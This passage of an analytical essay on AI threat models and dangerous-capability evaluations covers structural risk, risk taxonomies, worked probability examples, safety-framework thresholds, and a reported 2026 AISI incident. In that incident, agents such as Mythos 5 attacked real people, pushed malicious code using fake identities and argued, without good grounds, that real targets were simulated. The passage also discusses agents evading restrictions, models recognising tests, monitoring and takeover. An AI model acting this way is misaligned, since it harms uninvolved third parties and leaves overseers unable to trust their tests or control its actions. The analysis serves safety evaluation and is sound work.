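These conditions could also help an AI system take over. If a few governments or companies have already given their AI systems a lot of power, those systems need less ability to seize the rest. They also risk less by trying, so even a system with a fairly weak drive for power might try. A divided society would be slower to notice and respond. Bales presents this as a reason to think takeover more likely during a polycrisis, not as an independent argument that it will happen.

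*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* divides response capacity into the ability to recognize a problem, to act on it and to coordinate with others. A threat that damages any of these can grow as a result and then damage them further. HIV, for example, destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it, and people then die of infections that are usually minor. The point of no return may come well before the final collapse, which is a reason to deal with threats early.

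Bales deliberately leaves out AI's benefits and interactions that would reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation. This choice is fair because a threat model is meant to explore how things could go badly, but it means the model provides no estimate of how likely the outcome is.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

These writers were mostly academics. An AI developer has to decide which risks its own staff will work on. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe, who had co-written the 2019 critique, is one of the authors. They group risks into four areas:

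| Area | How the harm arises | Main driver | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes | A hostile user | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | A hostile AI | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it | A complex world | No |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | No |

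Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They leave out structural risks because this area is much bigger, each risk often needs its own solution, and a developer can do little about risks that call for new norms or institutions. They add that some technical work will still help with structural risks. For example, if developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, governments could hold models to standards that are hard to specify precisely.

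These are reasons for a developer to work on something else, but they are not evidence that structural risks are less likely or less severe, and Shah and colleagues do not say that they are. The document is one company's research plan, and anyone who used it to judge where the danger lies would be misreading it.

The definition of structural risk also excludes many enabling conditions, because it covers only harms that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls. The Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify, because better monitoring at OpenAI could have stopped it. An analyst would classify it as misalignment, and any commercial pressure behind the missing monitors would have no obvious place in the analysis. Shah and colleagues say the areas overlap and should be combined when necessary, but that helps little if one of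 them is out of scope.

However, much of their plan concerns enabling conditions. To prevent misuse, they want to restrict who can use dangerous capabilities, secure the model's weights against theft and monitor for suspicious requests. They would also use AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, which reduces vulnerability in Liu and colleagues' sense. Their second line of defence against misalignment treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access. So the claim that threat models don't record conditions is wrong here, and the claim that they give conditions little weight is only partly right, because the plan gives considerable weight to conditions that a developer controls but very little to competition and institutions.

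### How the MIT repository codes causes

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the risks of AI. Their causal taxonomy, which the MIT tracker also applies to incidents, consists of three questions. They had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
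| Is the outcome intended? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" covers risks that arise from interaction between people and AI, and risks whose description was unclear. Each risk gets one of three answers to each of three questions, so there are 27 possible codes. The most common is an intentional human act after deployment (18 percent), followed by an unintentional act by an AI after deployment (14 percent).

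An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably be coded as an intentional act by an AI before deployment, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Fewer than 2 percent of the coded risks combine those three attributes. The code would be the same regardless of whether anyone had been monitoring the agents, their tasks were possible, or a warning had reached the right people. It also could not be used to record that two conditions had to occur together, or that one made the other more likely.

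Some of these conditions appear elsewhere in the repository. A second taxonomy divides risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains, including competitive dynamics and governance failure, but it lists them separately from cyberattacks. Suppose a race between companies leads one of them to cut short its testing, and its model then attacks a hospital. The repository can hold entries for both the race and the attack, but it doesn't record that the race made the attack more likely. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository omits interactions between risks, as well as the likelihood and severity of each risk.

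The shares also describe how people write about AI risk, not how harm comes about. The coders followed each document's wording, so a risk counts as caused by AI if the document presents it that way. Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks attributed to people and technical standards for those attributed to AI. This assumes that the remedy should target whatever is named as the cause. The Tempe crash is a counterexample, because the NTSB named the operator's failure as the probable cause but addressed its recommendations to others.

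The repository is good evidence against the claim that enabling conditions go unrecorded. More than three quarters of its documents cover socioeconomic and environmental harm, which includes competition and governance failure, though a document could qualify by discussing only jobs or energy use. The repository also supports the claim about weight, since the typical document covers about a third of the subdomains and, according to Slattery and colleagues, existing taxonomies rarely develop a theory of how human decisions and AI behavior interact.

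### One scenario calculated two ways

The importance of such interactions is easier to see with numbers. All of the following are invented. In a given year, there is a 50 percent chance that a criminal group gets hold of a capable AI model, a 10 percent chance that it then attacks a power grid, and a 20 percent chance that the attack causes a major blackout. As a single path, this gives:

P(harm) = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

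An analyst looking at these numbers would probably try to keep the model away from criminals. The 20 percent looks like a fact about the attack, but it may be an average over grids in very different states. Suppose that one grid in five is unprepared, with old equipment and no practised way of running without its computers. An attack succeeds 80 percent of the time against an unprepared grid and 5 percent of the time against a prepared one. If c stands for the condition of the grid, then:

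P(harm) = sum over c of P(c) × P(attack given c) × P(blackout given attack and c)

= 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01

The total is the same, but four fifths of the risk now comes from the unprepared fifth of grids. If every grid were prepared, the risk would fall to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a quarter of what it was.

Criminals may also prefer easy targets. Suppose that the yearly chance of an attack is 15 percent for an unprepared grid and 2.5 percent for a prepared one. The average is still 5 percent, but the risk becomes:

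0.2 × 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.025

This is two and a half times the figure from the single path, although the average chance of an attack is unchanged. Multiplying averages along a path underestimates the risk when one condition makes several steps more likely.

The case for changing conditions becomes stronger when several paths share one. Going back to attackers with no preference, suppose that two other events could also cause a blackout, with the same chances of success:

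| Path | Yearly chance that it starts | Risk now | Risk if every grid is prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack with AI | 5% | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| AI software that runs the grid fails | 4% | 0.8% | 0.20% |
| An AI agent gets out of a test and attacks | 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Total (ignoring two in one year) | | 2.0% | 0.50% |

Stopping the criminals completely would halve the total risk. Preparing the grids would cut it by three quarters, even though some attacks would still succeed. More generally, let f be the fraction of the total risk that a change in the condition removes, s the share of the risk that comes from one path, and b the fraction of that path that a safeguard blocks. Changing the condition prevents more harm when:

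f > s × b

Here f is 0.75, s is 0.5 and b is 1. A more realistic safeguard that stopped half the criminals would remove only a quarter of the total risk.

Blocking a path can also be the better choice. If owners could prepare only half of the unprepared grids, f would fall to 0.375, and stopping the criminals completely would prevent more harm. The same is true if one path accounts for nearly all the risk, as when s is 0.9. Stopping the criminals would also prevent more harm for the same money if preparing the grids cost three times as much.

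A path may also depend very little on the condition. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an attack by a much more capable AI system, which succeeds 95 percent of the time against an unprepared grid and 90 percent of the time against a prepared one. Preventing this attack would remove the roughly 1.8 percentage points of risk that the path adds. Preparing every grid would remove about 1.5 points across all four paths, nearly all of it from the first three.

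Real attackers also adapt. They might switch from a well-prepared grid to a water supply, or from one AI model to another, so both kinds of measure may prevent less than these figures suggest.

### Objections to working on conditions

Conditions can be too vague to use in such a calculation. One of the two writers of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* later doubted the value of the structural category, commenting that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three. Bales has a similar difficulty with counting harms, since disinformation spread on Monday could be counted separately from disinformation spread on Tuesday. A reasonable test is whether two people could check a condition and agree on the answer. "Weakened societal resilience" fails this test, but "the operator can restart the grid without a network connection" passes.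 The objection is a good reason to state conditions more precisely, and it applies more to the accumulative and polycrisis models than to conditions in general.

Some conditions are also hard to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that no common authority can make countries cooperate, and that an agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, clear limits, ways to check compliance and credible penalties. They point to past agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Such agreements show that countries can coordinate, but not that they would do so in time for AI. But many conditions are much easier to change than an arms race, since sealing a test network or limiting a token's permissions doesn't require a treaty.

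A condition that lies outside every organisation may be nobody's responsibility. This is close to Google DeepMind's reason for excluding structural risks, which is fair for a single developer. But if every developer reasons this way, governments have to address those risks, and they can't do it by copying the developers' threat models. Kasirzadeh suggests that separate bodies could monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

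The word "structural" can also obscure real responsibility. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's approach, observed that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Liu and colleagues' distinction between omission, negligence and intention helps here because it prompts an analyst to find out who could have acted.

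The most serious objection is that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might need very few enabling conditions. In the paperclip scenario, the AI can overcome any defence, so strengthening society's defences achieves little. A footnote in *Disempowerment spirals* raises a similar objection, that humanity may not be powerful enough in the first place to foresee such threats or coordinate against them. *Disempowerment spirals* treats this as a stretch, because humanity would probably still control the process in its early stages. Bales's polycrisis model avoids the objection by assuming that AI changes society slowly enough for people to keep up and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions.

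Bales's point about takeover is a partial reply. The state of a society could decide the outcome if a system were barely able, or barely unable, to overpower a healthy one. It could not if the system were far more capable than that, and aligning the system or not building it would then matter much more. But competition and weak regulation affect whether a company builds such a system and how carefully, so these conditions could still matter a great deal, although they would have to change before the system existed.

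Changing conditions would therefore plausibly prevent more harm from threats that prepared institutions could withstand, especially when several threats exploit the same weakness. This is much less plausible for a system that could defeat even prepared institutions, although changing the conditions that lead someone to build it might still prevent more harm. Each kind of threat's share of the total risk depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly, which none of these threat models estimates.

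## Dangerous-capability evaluations

Each dangerous-capability evaluation measures how capable one AI model is at one kind of task. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations, and developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The evaluations focus on what a model can do and leave out most of the circumstances in which someone would use it.

### What an evaluation varies and what it holds fixed

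The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent has to break into. A month after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, AISI tested a newer version of the model on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

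Dangerous-capability evaluations vary the model, its tools and how much compute it can use. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes budgets of up to 100 million tokens, with performance still improving at that limit. The test ranges consistently had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore warned that Mythos Preview might not be able to attack well-defended systems.

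With only ten attempts, a score of 6 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. The missing defenders could make a bigger difference than that. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes 20 steps and that defenders have a 10 percent chance of stopping it at each one. A 60 percent success rate then becomes:

0.6 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.07

The number of copies has the opposite effect. If an attacker can run ten copies against a range like Cooling Tower, and each has an independent 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

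1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The model is the same in both calculations. Its success rate per attempt is a poor measure of risk without information about who is defending and how many attempts the attacker gets.

### From a test result to safeguards

Most large developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds and commits the company to specific actions when a model reaches one. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. OpenAI's framework required sufficient safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability was "Critical". Google DeepMind's required an adequate safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical levels. Anthropic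 has since revised its policy several times, and the current version took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Framework | Trigger | What it refers to beyond capability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets" | Attackers' present limits; targets' defences |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Targets' defences |
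| Google DeepMind, cyber | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Expected harm, which depends on attackers and victims |
| Anthropic, cyber (2025, since replaced) | Can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Nothing explicit |
| Anthropic, AI research (2026) | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | The overall pace of research |

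The Mythos Preview result shows how hard these thresholds are to apply. If an OpenAI model had produced it, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a cyber range without defenders counts as a reasonably hardened target. The threshold depends on how well the target is defended, which the test did not vary, so OpenAI could not have determined from the score alone whether the safeguards were required.

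The thresholds therefore include some conditions, but none of the triggers in the table refers to who has access to the model, whether anyone monitors it or how many copies run. OpenAI's framework partly makes up for this by requiring a new assessment after a significant change in deployment, such as the release of a model's weights. Otherwise, conditions appear mainly in the safeguards required once a model reaches a threshold, which include restricted access and monitoring.

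Tests of a single model cannot fully measure progress towards Anthropic's threshold for AI research, because the pace of research also depends on computing power, staff and other models. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both conclusions can be true because the first concerns the company's overall progress and the second concerns one model.

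Anthropic also weighs conditions in its wider assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on claims about what they can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and how far monitoring and other measures would limit the harm. The report treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. Anthropic therefore pays more attention to where its models run than its thresholds alone suggest.

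### Why developers start with capability

The main argument for this design is that a model's capabilities limit what can go wrong. A model that cannot break into a network won't do it on a criminal's orders, through a misunderstanding or because someone configured a test badly. One test can therefore rule out many threats, including some that nobody has thought of. This is why AISI switches off developers' safeguards to find out the most a model can do.

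Developers can also test capability before release, even though they don't yet know what customers will connect the model to. The results remain relevant when conditions change. For example, someone who steals a model's weights gets its abilities without the developer's monitoring, so an assessment that relied on that monitoring would have to be redone.

However, the limit is only as reliable as the test. If Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, its score at that budget was not its maximum. The limit also applies to each attempt, not the total, as the example of ten copies shows.

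A more serious problem is that capability tests are reassuring only while models fail them. Once a model can break into networks, whether harm follows depends on what the model is inclined to do and the conditions around it. AISI expects that cyber ranges without defences will soon be unable to distinguish between the most capable models. The case for concentrating on capability is therefore much weaker than it was a few years ago.

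### Marginal risk and uplift

Several thresholds concern the help that a model adds to what people could do without it. This is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

Amazon's cyber threshold, for instance, covers help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so the measurement depends on which tools are already available. This creates a loophole if a company compares each new model only with the last one. Suppose the company accepts any model that adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of a successful attack. Five releases that add 2 points each would all pass, although together they add 10. Comparing every model with the tools available on a fixed date would close the loophole.

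Researchers measure this kind of help in human-uplift studies, which give some people a model and others only ordinary tools. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse, randomly assigning them to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

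The trial found no clear uplift, but it could not rule out a substantial one. It is more informative about the difference between capability and risk. Models at that time did well on written biology tests, yet this did little for novices at a laboratory bench. The written tests had not accounted for the novices' lack of practical skill. The result may not hold for more skilled people, or for current models, which are more than a year newer.

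### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, think that governments preparing for a loss of control over AI should work on the circumstances around a system. They call capabilities and propensities intrinsic factors, and they set these aside because researchers do not yet understand well enough how they contribute. They concentrate on three extrinsic factors:

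- Deployment context: what a system is for, together with the environment in which it runs.
- Affordances: the resources and opportunities that the environment gives it to affect the world.
- Permissions: what it has authorization to do with those affordances.

In the PocketOS case, the deployment context was a programming task at a company whose customers depended on live data, Railway's API was an affordance, and the token carried the permissions. Under Stix and colleagues' approach, the company would ask whether the task needed the affordance, work out everything the affordance made possible, and then cut the permissions to the minimum. A company could take these steps without testing the model.

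Stix and colleagues argue more broadly that companies and governments have strong incentives to use AI in more critical settings and to give it wider affordances and permissions. Unless someone manages this, they argue, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They give no probabilities, though, and their argument rests heavily on the assumption that these incentives will prevail.

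Affordances also make agents useful, so restricting them reduces usefulness in a way that sealing a test network does not. Whether restrictions work also depends partly on the model's capabilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found ways around theirs, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting more access, so evaluators still have to test models for that ability.

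### Thresholds stated as probabilities

Kasirzadeh wrote in 2024 about measurement problems in companies' safety frameworks and how to make their measurements more valid and reliable. A test is reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A cyber range could be very reliable and still be a poor measure of danger to networks that have defenders.

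Jackson and colleagues cite this work among several calls to move beyond capability evaluations alone. They find that many cyber thresholds rest only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. They want quantitative thresholds that mark where risk becomes intolerable, and propose estimating the risk with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. Analysts can use it to combine evaluation results with data on attackers and defences in one estimate, and update the estimate when any of these changes.

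Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal information. A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how it works. Before testing, analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model gives phishers substantial help. Models that do so show it in a test 80 percent of the time, and other models do so 20 percent of the time. If this model shows it, the probability becomes:

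(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Now suppose that an organisation's yearly chance of a serious breach depends on the model and on the organisation's email filter:

| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives substantial help | 10% | 2% |
| Model does not | 4% | 1% |

If half of all organisations have weak filters, the average risk is 6 percent with the help and 2.5 percent without it. The estimate after the test is:

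0.63 × 6% + 0.37 × 2.5% ≈ 4.7%

Before the test, the risk was about 3.6 percent. If the limit is 4 percent, the test result raises the risk above it. If every organisation had a strong filter, the same result would give a risk of only about 1.6 percent. A developer or a government could respond by changing the model or improving the filters, and the calculation would show which reduced the risk more.

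Under this approach, a company could get below the limit by guessing optimistically about its filters, and outsiders would find the guess hard to check. Jackson and colleagues stress that they are offering a method, not a definitive threshold. A capability threshold is cruder but harder to dispute. A sensible combination would use the capability threshold to decide when a company must do the fuller calculation, and have an outside body choose the figures for the defences.

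### The 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet during one of AISI's own capability evaluations, which are meant to help prevent such incidents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs agents took a total of 19 such actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides what goes into it. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

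| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

All the models worked on the same challenge with internet access, so the choice of model made a difference. But the runs were not entirely independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

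AISI also identified several enabling conditions. It had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going out of bounds, although in others an agent misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against other people, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI relied on general security monitoring, which did not raise an alert until 28 July, three days after the behavior began.

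AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. The same access became more dangerous because the models had improved. Assessing capability and conditions separately is therefore artificial, and an organisation that reviews its safeguards only when it changes them will miss the problem. Anthropic notes that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI is also adding live monitoring and checks to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.

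Like Anthropic's four incidents and the attack on Hugging Face, this one happened during a test of hacking ability. This is partly because such tests ask models to attack something, and partly because testers remove safeguards, including those the evaluation is meant to show a model needs. A framework that applied its safeguards only at release would not cover this testing period.

### Replaying the incident

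In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI varied the situation and kept the model the same to find out why Mythos 5 acted as it did. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited a summary from just before the main attack and let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation with no internet access. They first replaced words such as "persona", which had wrongly suggested that the people involved were simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

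The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 carried on in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25. As an attributable fraction, the share of attacks prevented by the explicit ban was:

(25/25 − 3/25) / (25/25) = 0.88

The fraction for the facts about the maintainer was about zero. Preparing an attack counts as carrying on in these figures. The replays began after the model had committed to its plan, so they don't show what effect the same information would have had at the start.

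The researchers also paused the task at the same point and asked the model about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked when left to continue the task, which is evidence that a mistaken belief alone does not explain its conduct.

The model's answer to a direct question may not show what it treated as true while working, and its working notes often describe the target as simulated. But when asked, it gave poor grounds for this view. It frequently pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real developers use. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument,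 all of which favored the view that allowed the attack to continue. A belief that responds so little to evidence is not an ordinary mistake, and labeling real systems more clearly would probably not correct it.

Anthropic's own reruns differed somewhat, in that an outright statement that a machine was on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 from using its original route. The attack was different, though, and so was the form in which the model encountered the statement. In both sets of experiments an explicit limit had a large effect, and nobody had set that limit in AISI's incident. The replays therefore show that the model had a fault and that an easily set limit would have suppressed most of it.

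### The same models in other situations

AISI also wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which a model was stuck on a hacking challenge and could go after an uninvolved third party. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and what mainly held it back when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
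| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5's rate would probably rise if it became more skilled or if someone removed the practical barriers. The replays support this. When GPT-5.5 was put in Mythos 5's position, with the groundwork for the attack already done, it frequently continued the attack. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also frequently continued, although they almost never got that far in the scenarios. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never continued. The two experiments count different actions, since the replays include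 preparation, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that taking over a half-finished attack is itself a dangerous condition.

The benefit of changing the model depends on the situation too. By these figures, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 would prevent

(0.60 − 0.01) / 0.60 ≈ 98%

of the attempts, compared with the 62 percent of harmful runs worked out from Anthropic's replication. Neither is *the* effect of changing the model. An evaluation that reports one rate per model hides this, even if its authors describe the setup in full. The neglect lies less in failing to record conditions than in not varying them.

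### When models recognize a test

AISI says that finding out whether models will misbehave when given the opportunity is much harder than finding out what they can do. One reason is the number of possible situations. Each of the 16 clarifications in the replays could be present or absent, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, so the researchers tried random selections. Sampling works well for conditions with large effects, such as an explicit ban, but it can miss rare combinations. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 10,000 uses, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, even though it would occur about 100 times a day in a system with a million daily uses.

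Models can also notice that they are being tested, which biases the results in two directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people, so the test exaggerates the danger. In 89 percent of the scenario runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. A model that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, and the test then understates the danger.

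The second bias is a problem for the newer Claude models. In just 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its working notes that it might be in an alignment test. Its successors did this much more often and misbehaved much less. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or recognition of the tests explains the improvement.

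The difference could be large. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. By a common statistical rule, zero cases in n independent runs mean that the true rate is probably below 3/n, here 1 percent. But suppose that the model recognized nine in ten of the tests and always behaved well in those. Only 30 runs would then be informative about its behavior elsewhere, and the limit would be:

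3 / 30 = 10%

The invented figure of nine in ten could be too high or too low, and a company that relied on the 1 percent could not tell. Making simulations more realistic helps, but models are getting better at recognizing them. Discarding every run in which a model mentions a simulation would not solve the problem, because models sometimes do this in real situations too. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real, and Mythos 5 called real people simulated before it targeted them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior in tests as important evidence regardless of what the model writes about its surroundings.

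This uncertainty is a reason to change conditions first where possible. Without internet access, none of the 19 actions in AISI's incident could have reached anyone outside, whichever model was running. Engineers can check directly that a connection is closed, and a closed connection protects people whatever the model believes, even if it suspects a test. AISI (2026) now holds that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

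When an agent needs the internet for its work, its developer has to rely more on what the model is inclined to do, which current evaluations measure worst. Testing each model with and without a clear limit, a solvable task and a visible monitor would at least show which of these conditions its good behavior depends on. The developer could then make those conditions part of the model's release terms.
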